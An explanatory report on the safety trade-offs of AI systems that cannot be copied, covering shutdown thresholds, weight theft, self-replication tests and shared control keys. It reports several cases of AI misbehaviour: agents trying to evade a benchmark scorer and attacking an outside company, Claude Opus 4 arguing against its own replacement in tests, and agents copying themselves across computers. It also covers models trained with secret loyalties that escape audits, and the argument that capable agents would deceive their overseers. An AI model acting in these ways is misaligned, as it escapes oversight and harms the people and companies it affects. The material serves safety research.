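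With only one system, developers could keep detailed logs where the system couldn't alter them, and later repeat a conversation with it. The logs would take up some storage, but the larger problem is that the results would be uncertain, because the system would have had other conversations in the meantime and the first repeat could affect the second. Air accident investigators often find the cause of a crash from recorders and wreckage, but they can usually examine another aircraft of the same type as well.

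### When to shut the system down

Having no backup also changes how strong the evidence of danger must be before a developer should stop a system. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *L* the loss if a dangerous system keeps running, *d* the loss from downtime and *V* the value of the system.

Keeping the system running has an expected cost of *pL*. If the developer has a backup, stopping costs only *d*, so it should stop when

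*pL* > *d*, or *p* > *d*/*L*

If the developer has no backup and stopping destroys the system, it also loses *V*. It should then stop when

*pL* > *V* + *d*, or *p* > (*V* + *d*)/*L*

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is £1,000 million, *d* is £2 million and *V* is £200 million. The developer should stop once the probability of danger exceeds 2/1,000 (0.2%) if there is a backup, or 202/1,000 (20.2%) if there isn't.

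Suppose the evidence suggests a 5% chance that the system will cause a disaster, which makes the expected loss £50 million. A developer with a backup should stop running the system, because it can avoid that loss for £2 million. A developer without a backup would have to give up £202 million to avoid it, so on these numbers it should keep the system running.

The second threshold is 1 + *V*/*d* times the first, or 101 times here, whatever the size of *L*. The lack of a backup therefore matters most for a valuable system that could be switched off for a while with little disruption.

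The calculation slightly overstates the threshold for the developer without a backup, because a system that turns out to be dangerous probably wasn't worth £200 million. If the developer counts *V* as lost only when the system was safe, it should stop when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*V* + *d*. The threshold then falls to 202/1,200, or 16.8%, which is still 84 times as high as with a backup.

The threshold also depends on who suffers the loss. If nine-tenths of the damage would fall on other people and the developer ignored their share, it would use an *L* of £100 million. Its threshold would then be 2% with a backup but 202% without one, in which case no amount of evidence would make stopping worthwhile for the developer.

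A backup may have the same fault as the system it replaces. In that case *d* has to include repair time, which could be much longer than OpenAI's 24 hours. But the developer can still shut the faulty system down before investigating. If there is no backup and a shutdown would destroy the system, the developer has to investigate while the system is still running.

### Pausing without destroying

The 20.2% threshold depends on the assumption that stopping the system destroys it, and most digital machines keep their weights when they are off. Let *q* be the probability that the system fails to restart properly. Without a backup, the developer should then stop when *pL* > *qV* + *d*. With the same illustrative numbers, the thresholds are:

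| Chance that the system fails to restart | Probability of danger above which to stop |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 20.2% |

A system that nobody can copy but that always restarts has the same threshold as one with a backup. Premise 3 of the argument, that shutdown destroys something nobody can replace, therefore fails for any system that developers can reliably pause. An ordinary computer can save its running state to its own storage before it switches off, so *q* should be small. Some analog memory cells drift over time, so a machine built from them might behave differently after a long pause. Developers might also find it hard to estimate *q* for a one-of-a-kind machine, because each test of the pause carries the risk they want to measure.

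Being able to replace the system also lowers the threshold. If the developer could recreate it by rerunning its training for £20 million, *V* would be £20 million and the threshold would be 2.2%. Including the longer downtime would raise the threshold somewhat.

### Readable machines and sister systems

Researchers may be able to inspect a system that nobody can copy, which would weaken premise 2. Inspection of a digital system has to be limited, though, because anyone who reads all the weights can write them down and so make a copy. A designer could show researchers the network's activity on chosen questions and keep the weights hidden, but the researchers would have to trust that the display was complete. Analog hardware has an advantage here, because researchers might measure every component of a machine built for mortal computation and still be unable to make another chip behave the same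 way.

Developers could also build several similar systems and keep some for risky tests. Aircraft manufacturers do this when they bend a test airframe's wings until the wings break. But two aircraft built to the same plans are much more alike than two models from separate training runs. Tests on a sister system would be good at finding faults in the design or the data, but worse at finding faults that arose by chance in one training run.

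Each sister needs its own training, which would probably cost more than $10 million for a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But a sister could take over when the main system stopped, which would lower *V* and make the developer more willing to stop it.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Copies are less useful for testing if a model can tell it is being tested and changes its behavior. *‘Regulating advanced AI systems’ with Michael Cohen* (2024), a seminar announcement from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised this doubt about safety tests in general.

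The agents that attacked Hugging Face are recent evidence that the problem is real. They were working on a published benchmark, and many had tasks that its makers had accidentally made impossible. The agents inferred from the benchmark's paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any solution that broke the rules. They tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to hide what they had done. METR believes that OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were trying to evade.

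An agent that edits its own record to get a better score provides poor evidence of how it would treat customers. The agents in this episode recognised a test and behaved worse. The episode doesn't show how often models recognise a test, or how often they behave better because of it.

This weakens premise 1, but a system with only one copy has no advantage here, because it might recognise a test just as easily when engineers took it offline. Copying also offers a partial remedy, since engineers can replay a real day's conversations to a copy so that the test looks like ordinary work. They can also give two copies the same task, remove the signs of a test from one of them, and see whether the copies behave differently. With a single system, the most realistic test is real use, during which it can cause real harm.

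### Systems that nobody can safely test

Some researchers doubt that testing can work at all for sufficiently capable agents. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues are most concerned about agents that learn from rewards and can plan over long periods far more effectively than people.

Suppose developers give such an agent the goal of getting as much reward as possible, and keep the ability to withhold the reward if it misbehaves. The agent would get more reward if people couldn't interfere, so it has a strong incentive to remove them from the process if it ever can, and an incentive to deceive them until then. Cohen and colleagues extend the point to capable long-term planning agents in general, because human interference could obstruct many other goals as well.

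*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, describes the difficulty of finding out whether an agent would escape human control without giving it a chance to do so. A capable agent may behave well because it notices that the test offers no real chance to escape, but if the chance is real, the agent may take it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the regulation of AI agents, likewise describes testing advanced agents in real environments for threats to humanity's survival as dangerous in itself.

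Cohen and colleagues conclude that tests are unlikely to reveal these tendencies in time. They propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

The Hugging Face incident is evidence both for and against this argument. OpenAI's test revealed that its agents would attack an outside company, so testing can still uncover dangerous behaviour in current systems. But the test revealed this through a real attack, because the isolation had failed. The argument also concerns agents more capable than these, which might be better at hiding what they would do.

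If Cohen and colleagues are right, premise 1 doesn't apply to such agents. A copy would be as capable as the original, so testing it would present the same dilemma. Removing the copies wouldn't solve the dilemma either, which is why Cohen and colleagues object to building such agents at all.

### Deleting one copy and deleting the last

So far, *V* has stood for what the system is worth to people. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that an AI system might one day matter for its own sake, and that the number of copies could then affect how wrong it is to delete one.

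Aaronson began his 2016 talk *Can computers become conscious?* by noting that people know how to copy a program, rerun it from a different starting point and move it to another machine, but nobody knows how to do any of this with a brain. If a good enough copy of a person had to be accurate down to the quantum level, making one would be physically impossible, for the same reason that a forger can't copy Wiesner's quantum banknotes.

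Aaronson considered the possibility that a person's identity depends on details of this kind. Murder would then destroy something unique that nobody could recover even in principle. He suggested that deleting five of ten copies of an AI program would be "at most like assault, or some sort of misdemeanor offense". He added that a program anyone can copy and predict might have no experiences at all, in which case deleting even the last copy wouldn't be murder, but he would keep that copy to be safe.

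Few of the uncopyable systems described earlier would count as unique in this sense. A model locked to one chip still consists of ordinary bits, and the laws of physics don't stop anyone from reading them. Aaronson's idea also requires a conscious being to keep turning microscopic details, unmeasured since the early universe, into large-scale effects. An analog chip wouldn't meet this condition just because its components were hard to measure. But his caution about the last copy applies to any system with only one copy.

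The newsletter Exolymph (2016) tried to refute Aaronson with a thought experiment in which ten copies of the writer's brain exist. It is hard to believe that killing five of them would be a minor offence if all ten were awake and living separate lives. Aaronson raised a different difficulty in his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, where he wondered how whether an act is murder could depend on whether someone had a printout of the code in a closet on the other side of the world.

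An AI system's weights are distinct from its running state, which includes its memories. If a developer deletes five stored files with identical weights and keeps a sixth, it can recreate the other five from that file. But if it deletes five assistants that have each spent a year with a different customer, five sets of memories are lost even though the weights survive. Anyone who thinks the assistants might have interests of their own has much more reason to object to the second deletion than to the first.

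This concern would make a developer slower to stop a dangerous system if stopping destroyed it. If the developer in the earlier example added £300 million to *V* for the possible moral harm, its threshold for stopping would rise from 20.2% to 50.2%. A reliable way to pause the system would remove most of the conflict, because the developer could stop it without deleting anything.

### Keeping the weights of retired models

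Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its released models partly because of concerns like these. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists four downsides of retiring a model. Some users prefer the model to its successors, and researchers can no longer study it. Retirement is also a safety risk, because some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Finally, the model might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, though Anthropic considers this the most speculative of the four.

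In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it was about to be taken offline and replaced, especially if the replacement didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but turned to harmful ones when the scenario allowed no others. Anthropic hopes that milder retirement conditions, along with better training, will make such behaviour less likely. A developer that could stop its system only by destroying it couldn't offer those conditions. The evidence comes from invented situations, though, and Anthropic doesn't report that promising milder conditions has changed how its models behave.

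Anthropic calls its promise to preserve model weights a small, low-cost first step. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing one copy of V4-Pro's 3.2 terabytes of weights would cost less than $800 a year. Keeping a model available to the public costs far more. Anthropic says in *Model deprecations*, a page for customers, that it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Until then, outside researchers can't compare them with newer ones, even though the weights still exist.

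Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences it expresses, without promising to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more help for users who had become attached to a model. In response, Anthropic developed a standard procedure and published a trial support page. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

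If a model existed on only one machine, a developer that had promised to preserve it couldn't do so by storing a file. The developer would have to keep that machine working for as long as the promise lasted, and a single fire could make that impossible.

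## Does preventing copies make a system easier to contain?

The LessWrong participants who wanted an uncopyable AI reasonably worried that copies could keep a dangerous model running after its developer shut it down. If the AI company behind the energy supplier's assistant found that its model was dangerous, it could switch off its own servers within minutes, but this would stop the model only if nobody else had the weights. A thief or careless employee might have put a copy elsewhere, or the model might have copied itself to a machine the company didn't know about. If the system existed in one place and couldn't leave it, switching off one machine would be enough.

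### How weights have escaped

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people who had already downloaded the weights kept them. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model that turned out to come from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

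In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells AI-written stories and AI-generated images. The stolen models soon appeared on file-sharing networks.

Meta and Mistral lost control of files they had given to outsiders. They could have prevented both leaks by keeping the models on their own servers, where they could still have made as many copies as they liked. Intruders took NovelAI's files from the company itself, so a developer that keeps copies also has to protect them from theft.

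*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security against them. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, roughly ten experienced professionals with $1 million. Level 5 is meant to stop a leading state that has made the theft a top priority and can spend years and up to $1 billion on it. RAND judged that no company could reach level 5 at the time.

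When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new security measures should protect the weights against most criminal groups. It didn't claim they could stop the most sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted the company. This protection is close to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework from the same year recommends about level 4 as a target for models that could fully automate AI research.

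One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A terabyte of weights would take less than three hours to steal at 100 megabytes per second, but more than 11 days at 1 megabyte per second. At the lower speed, the computers could still send customers over a hundred long answers every second, because text takes up very little space. A thief willing to accept a somewhat damaged model could shorten the wait by compressing the weights first.

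### Why a released model is hard to recall

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide they must. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He argues that governments would find it much easier to prevent a dangerous model from being trained than to contain it afterwards.

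His main reason is that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, which few places have, but running it may take only a few. If eight were enough, 100,000 GPUs could be split into 12,500 clusters, each running a copy. To stop people from using the model, inspectors would have to find every cluster.

Deleting the model wouldn't prove that no copies remain, even if the developer did so honestly. Ordinary training puts many copies of the weights on different chips and saves many checkpoints. Barnett notes that even tamper-proof logs of the whole process wouldn't rule out a hidden copy, since someone might have extracted the weights by measuring the hardware from outside. The developer would be in the best position to do this. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

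Easier containment is a good argument for a system that nobody could ever have copied, because inspectors could confirm it was gone by watching its destruction. It is a much weaker argument for locking a model to one machine after ordinary training, because rival governments couldn't be sure that the copies made during training were gone.

If only a small group has received the weights, the authorities might stop them from spreading further, but Barnett thinks it would be extremely hard to verify that they had succeeded. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that a developer can update the safety filters, cut off a user or shut the system down while its model is closed, but can do none of this to copies downloaded after a public release.

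Anyone who has the weights can also change the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. A developer's safety tests are therefore a poor guide to the versions that other people will make. Toh and Jain conclude that developers shouldn't publish the weights of the most capable models, though they would keep weaker ones open.

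Defenders benefit from downloadable weights too. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the July attack because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its analysis as an attempted attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter that month urging policymakers not to ban open weights. They accepted that the risks were real but argued that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities.

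### Could a model copy itself?

AISI also tests whether models have the separate skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet, such as obtaining computing power and paying for it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI published in December 2025, gives results across 11 of AISI's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

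Those results come from controlled environments with simplified tasks. The models did best at the early stages but struggled to install themselves on new hardware and keep access to it. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing.

AISI designed the benchmark mainly to rule out self-replication. A model that fails the component tasks probably can't copy itself, but a model that passes them all might still fail to combine them. The tests also don't measure whether a model would try to copy itself. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

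Palisade Research, a security laboratory, later tested the whole process by instructing AI agents to break into other computers and start working copies of themselves there. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the best success rate rose from 6% to 81% in the year to May 2026. In one run, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights moved between computers in four countries, and each successful move took about 50 minutes.

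The 81% figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, which didn't copy itself. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them install an open-weight model instead. Ordinary access control kept the closed models' weights in place, but it didn't stop the agents from spreading a different model. The closed models' developers could still copy those weights freely.

Palisade gave the target computers weak defences and told the agents which computers to attack. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly". He also doubts that a model could send 100 gigabytes through a company's network unnoticed every time it hacked a computer.

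O'Reilly's second objection is weaker for small models. At one byte per weight, a model with 9 billion weights takes up only 9 gigabytes. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic studied models of about this size on cheap household devices such as TV boxes. They report that a 9-billion-weight model got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

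Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps of self-replication, but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that these tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, but nobody has shown such a model spreading outside a test.

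The best evidence that models can replicate comes from the open-weight models in these experiments, which are already available to everyone. Making one new system uncopyable would not prevent copies of those models.

### Shutting down many copies

Even a very good search can miss a copy when there are many. Suppose the authorities have a 99% chance of finding and stopping each copy, and that success with one doesn't affect the others. The chance of stopping all *n* copies is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 copies and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 copies. In practice, the outcomes would be linked. A single security update might remove the copies from every device of one type, while all the copies in an uncooperative country might survive.

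A surviving copy matters more if it can reproduce. Suppose that the number of copies doubles in each period and that defenders then remove a fraction *r* of them. The number at the end of the period is

2(1 − *r*)*n*

so it falls only if defenders remove more than half of the copies each time.

Zhou and Freeman expect replication on household devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days. If copies doubled every three days, defenders who removed 60% of them every three days would need about three months to get from 1,000 copies to less than one, or about two weeks if they removed 90%. Palisade's public simulator produced a much faster spread, with 13,000 copies in 12 hours, or one doubling every 53 minutes. But it assumed an unlimited supply of vulnerable computers, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

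Barnett describes the desperate measures that might be needed to stop a dangerous model that had spread by itself. A RAND report considered shutting down the global internet, or disabling electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. Even these might fail, because some data centres have shielding.

This is where an uncopyable system would have its largest advantage. Its operators would need to find one machine whose location they already knew.

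### What copies learn from each other

That advantage has a price in capability, because a system without copies can't pool what it learns in the way Hinton described. Suppose that *N* identical models each study different text. If *g*₁ is the change that the first model's text calls for, *g*₂ the change for the second and so on, every model can then make the same update:

new weights = old weights + (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *N*

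Averaging across copies lets each one benefit from text that only the others were trained on. This works because a given weight does the same job in every copy, which isn't true of Hinton's analog devices.

Hinton says this sharing is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The training runs described earlier give an idea of the scale. One GPU would have needed more than three and a half years to train Open-1B. Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro in an ordinary rerun would take one GPU an estimated 800 to 1,100 years, even if the model could fit on it. A purpose-built machine could be far larger than one GPU, but it would still have to process all the training data itself.

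Devices that can't share weights can still teach each other through their answers, but answers carry much less information. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so an answer of 2,000 tokens carries at most 34,000 bits. A full set of changes to 8 billion weights, at 16 bits each, comes to 128 billion bits, nearly four million times as much. Many of those bits are redundant, so the real difference is smaller, but still large enough to explain why Hinton expects teaching between analog devices to be slow.

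A developer could get around this by training a digital model in the usual way and then destroying all but one copy. The model would keep everything it had learned, and would lose only the ability to pool what it learned later. But outsiders would have Barnett's problem of verifying that the other copies were gone. A machine that was uncopyable from the start would be easier to trust, but it would have learned alone and would probably be much less capable than its digital competitors.

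### Who should be able to make copies?

For someone deciding how to build an AI system, who can copy it matters more than whether it can be copied.

| Who can make copies | Testing | Theft | Complete shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Anyone can test and alter a copy | There is nothing left to steal | Practically impossible after many downloads |
| The developer's authorised staff | Staff can test copies and let outsiders do so | Hackers or insiders may take a copy | Possible if the developer knows where every copy is and nobody has stolen one |
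| One person | Depends on that person's help | Fewer people to bribe, but one person's access is enough | Depends on that person, who may have a hidden copy |
| Nobody | Only on the system in use | A thief has to take the machine | One machine to stop, but no backup |
| Only the system itself | Developers can't make a test copy | A thief might trick the system into making one | Requires finding copies that only the system may know about |

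The table's second row describes most closed models today, and encryption or hardware locks can extend some of the same protection to models on customers' machines. A developer doesn't need to give up its own copies to keep the model from outsiders.

Containing a system does require limiting the number of copies. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of getting the weights from any one storage site. Their chance of succeeding at least once in a year is about 3% with three sites and 63% with 100. RAND accordingly advised companies to keep weights in a small number of closely monitored places and to reduce the number of people with access.

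Going from three sites to one would reduce the risk of theft by only two percentage points. But if each site has a 2% chance each year of losing its copy through fire or error, a developer with one site has a 2% chance of losing the model, compared with 8 in a million with three. The real risk with three sites would be higher because one mistake can affect them all, as with the faulty script that wiped the AI company's servers and backups. Keeping a copy offline would reduce that risk, and an offline copy is also harder for a hacker to reach or for the model to copy.

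Allowing only one person to make copies would reduce the number of targets a little further, but everyone else would depend on that person staying available and honest. Requiring two employees to approve any copy of the weights makes theft by a single insider harder without giving either of them sole control.

If nobody can make copies, a complete shutdown is easiest to carry out, but developers may find it hardest to decide on because they need much stronger evidence of danger before they destroy something they can't restore. The situation in the last row is worse in almost every respect. Developers could create it by locking themselves out of a system that can still read its own weights, or by losing the originals of a model that has already escaped.

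### What one copy can still do

A system can cause harm over a network while its weights stay where they are. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026, using several models, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

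AISI could stop those agents quickly because they were running on its own systems, which supports part of the case for having few copies. But a single run was enough to cause an attack, which might have done its damage within the hour. Disconnecting the test from the internet would have prevented the attacks whether or not anyone could copy the models. Disconnecting the energy supplier's assistant would also protect the supplier better than limiting copies, but the assistant would be useless if it couldn't reach customers.

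The number of copies affects the scale of an attack. A machine that runs one task at a time couldn't have sent 700 agents against Hugging Face. But one fast machine can still do a great deal. A person reads perhaps five or six tokens per second, so a machine running at the speed Taalas claims for its chip could keep up with about 3,000 readers at once, if it could switch between conversations without slowing down.

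An AI that can't copy itself could still try to persuade an engineer to give it a network connection, or to leave it running after a warning. AISI found that larger models are better at changing people's political views, and that further training for persuasion can make small models about as persuasive as much larger ones. A single-device system might therefore be persuasive even if it had learned much less than its competitors. These experiments measured changes of opinion, though, and an engineer with strict instructions is harder to persuade.

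The system could also help build a successor that people can copy. Barnett counts models that could do this among the dangerous ones, even if they couldn't cause a catastrophe themselves. A successor wouldn't need the original's weights. The system could write better training code for its developers, or provide answers for someone else to distil into an open-weight model. Distillation might attract less attention than pre-training a new model.

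An AI that wanted to preserve its own goals would have a reason to hesitate to design a successor, because it couldn't be sure the successor would share those goals. An exact copy would avoid most of that uncertainty, so a barrier to copying might discourage such a system from spreading. The barrier wouldn't discourage a system that simply followed a developer's instruction to design the next model.

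## What happens when only the creator can change or stop the system?

A sole controller can cause trouble with any system, even one that is easy to copy. Suppose one engineer founded the AI company behind the energy supplier's assistant, and nobody else can change the model or switch it off. If she doesn't answer her phone, even a hundred backups of the weights would be of little use to the supplier, because only she can load a different version.

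### What a sole creator may hold

The founder's control depends on four things, and she could share any of them.

The founder signs each update with a secret number called a signing key, and the machines that run the model check the signature before they install anything. An engineer without the key could have a good repair and still be unable to install it.

Access to the machines includes administrator passwords and the keys to the building and its power supply. Knowledge of the system includes knowing which change would fix a fault, and how to stop the assistant halfway through a thousand refunds without paying any of them twice. Legal authority is the right to give orders about the system, sell it, or license it.

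Different people can hold different items on this list. A board may have the authority to order a shutdown when only the founder has the password, and a night guard may be able to cut the power without the authority to do so. It is also easier to give one person sole control over changing the system than over stopping it. A signing key can prevent everyone else from changing a model, but anyone who can reach the plug can still stop it, though crudely. To be the only person who could stop the system, the founder would have to keep everyone else away from the machines.

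### Four ways it can go wrong

The creator may be unavailable, refuse to act, act under coercion, or abuse the position. The damage depends on what the creator holds.

| | Signing key | Access to the machines | Knowledge | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | Nobody can install a repair | Someone has to break in or cut the power | Staff can see a fault but not its cause | Staff may wait for a court or the heirs to name a successor |
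| Refuses | Known faults stay in place | The creator can lock technicians out | A court can order an explanation but can't tell whether it is complete | Others have to sue to overrule the creator |
| Coerced | Every machine accepts the attacker's update | The attacker can keep the system running or take it | The attacker learns its weak points | Staff carry out orders that look lawful |
| Abuses the position | The creator can add hidden behaviour | The creator can read conversations and erase logs | Nobody else can recognise what has changed | The creator can dismiss anyone who objects |

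When only one person controls a system, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a failure was caused by that person's absence or misconduct. Gerald Cotten ran the Canadian cryptocurrency exchange QuadrigaCX. After he died in December 2018, the company told a court that only he had known the passwords to most of its customers' money. Nobody else could have shown customers the accounts, and the loss appeared to result from his death. In 2020, however, Ontario's securities regulator concluded that most of the missing money had gone before he died, about C$115 million of it through his own fraudulent trading.

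A creator can also refuse for sincere reasons. In July 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his managers the passwords to a network he had built because he thought they weren't competent to have them. The network kept running, as the energy supplier's assistant would, but for more than a week nobody else could change it. Childs then gave the passwords to the mayor while he was in jail.

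Governments can also coerce a creator through the courts. In February 2016 an American court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. iPhones accept only system software that Apple has signed, so the FBI wanted Apple to write and sign a special version. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case the next month after someone else found a way in. If other companies had been able to sign the software, the FBI would have had less reason to pursue Apple. A sole key holder with customers in several countries may also get contradictory orders.

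### A system loyal to one person

A creator who wants to abuse the position could train the system once to favour her, instead of giving it suspicious orders every day.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI might help a small group seize power. Leaders might replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Developers might build models that appear normal but are secretly loyal to one person or group. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse, and AI that could do those jobs would remove this check.

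The short lag between the leading models and their rivals gives some protection against exclusive access. But a coup can be over in days, so a four-month lead might suffice if the leading model were capable enough. If nobody could copy the model, the lead would probably last longer, because no spy or disgruntled employee could take the weights to a rival. However, a single machine could replace far fewer officials than a model with a million running copies, and current models can't do most of the work a coup would need.

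Open loyalty may not require special training. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models from different companies in a workplace where the model reported to a human supervisor. The models tended to serve the supervisor's incentives, even at the organisation's expense. Control tests suggested that they were responding to the chief executive's personal interests and not to the company's circumstances, such as how close it was to an earnings target. A founder who also supervised the system might therefore get some loyalty without asking for it. However, the experiments were about business decisions, and a model that skews a forecast for its supervisor might still refuse to help with a crime.

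Secret loyalties are harder to study because nobody knows of a real one. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open-weight models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to serve a particular politician. If a user with extreme views proposed a harmful act that would benefit this politician, the model was meant to encourage it. Otherwise, it was meant to behave like an ordinary assistant.

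The training set had about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the model encouraged a user with extreme views to carry out an act that would benefit a particular politician. In others, the user lacked those views or the act would have benefited a different politician, and the model refused. These refusals taught the model to be selective. On new conversations, the trained models encouraged the user about 70% of the time when both conditions were met, at most once in 40 conversations when the user lacked the extreme views, and at most once in 100 when the act would have benefited a different politician.

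Lamerton and Roger then tried to catch the models using only conversations, as an outside customer might. They asked the models directly about hidden loyalties, wrote the start of an answer for them to complete, and had them generate both sides of a conversation. These methods found nothing when the auditor knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it but not which politician it served. An auditor who knew the politician did a little better, with a success rate of 17% for the best method on the most talkative model and 0% for many others.

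An auditor could test every plausible beneficiary, but with 200 candidates, 50 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 200,000 conversations. The auditor would also need to compare the results carefully with those from ordinary models. When the auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, the smallest model without loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, more often than the version trained to be loyal.

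Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate 100 random conversations from each training set for signs of harm. When an eighth of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the harmful part. When only about 3% was harmful, one of three did, which would still be enough to start an investigation.

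These numbers are small, the models are far behind the leading ones, and the loyalty appeared less reliably outside the researchers' own test conversations. Methods that look inside the network might detect such loyalty better than conversations do. But only the creator has the training data and the weights, so outsiders need the creator's help to use the methods most likely to expose the creator. A more careful creator could also write training data that looks innocent to a monitor.

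### Sharing the keys

The company could reduce its dependence on the founder by splitting her key. Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The company picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It then gives three people one point each, at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, where the line's values are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key, which is the line's value at *x* = 0. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could have any value there. Real systems use much larger numbers and modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around to zero at a fixed limit.

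When a key is split among several holders, whoever reassembles it has the whole key. Newer methods avoid this by letting the holders sign together without ever putting the key in one place. The holders can also generate the key jointly, so that outsiders don't have to trust the founder's promise that she didn't keep the original.

Suppose the three holders are the founder, a cloud provider and a regulator. Each is unavailable 5% of the time and compromised 2% of the time, independently of the others. A compromised holder might have sold the key, lost it to a thief or given in to a threat. If any two of the three can act, the system fails to stop when at least two are unavailable:

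3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.73%

Someone can misuse the keys when at least two are compromised:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

The same method gives the other rules:

| Who can act | Nobody can act when needed | Someone can act wrongfully |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 5% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| All three together | 14.3% | 0.0008% |

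The two-of-three rule is better than a single holder in both respects. The calculation may slightly understate the rule's failure rate, because a compromised holder might also refuse to stop a dangerous system. In that case, each holder would fail to act 7% of the time, and the failure rate for two of three would rise to 1.4%.

### Why stopping and changing need different rules

A wrongful stop usually causes some downtime, while a wrongful change could put a backdoor in every copy. Delay also matters more for stopping a system than for changing it, because a dangerous system goes on doing harm until someone stops it, while one that needs a repair can stay switched off until the key holders answer.

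Take the earlier illustrative figures of £1,000 million for a disaster and £2 million for downtime, and treat the percentages in the table as yearly risks. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the system turns dangerous, and that it needs one urgent change a year. The expected yearly costs are then:

| Who can act | If the rule covers stopping | If the rule covers changing |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | £2.54 million | £20.1 million |
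| Any one of three | £0.12 million | £58.8 million |
| Any two of three | £0.36 million | £1.2 million |
| All three together | £7.13 million | £0.29 million |

On these numbers, any one holder should be able to stop the system, but a change should need all three, and letting any one holder make changes would be the worst rule. The any-one rule for stopping depends on a reliable restart. If a shutdown destroyed something worth £200 million, as in the earlier example, wrongful stops would raise the cost of that rule to nearly £12 million. The best rule for stopping would then be to require two of the three holders, at a cost of about £0.6 million.

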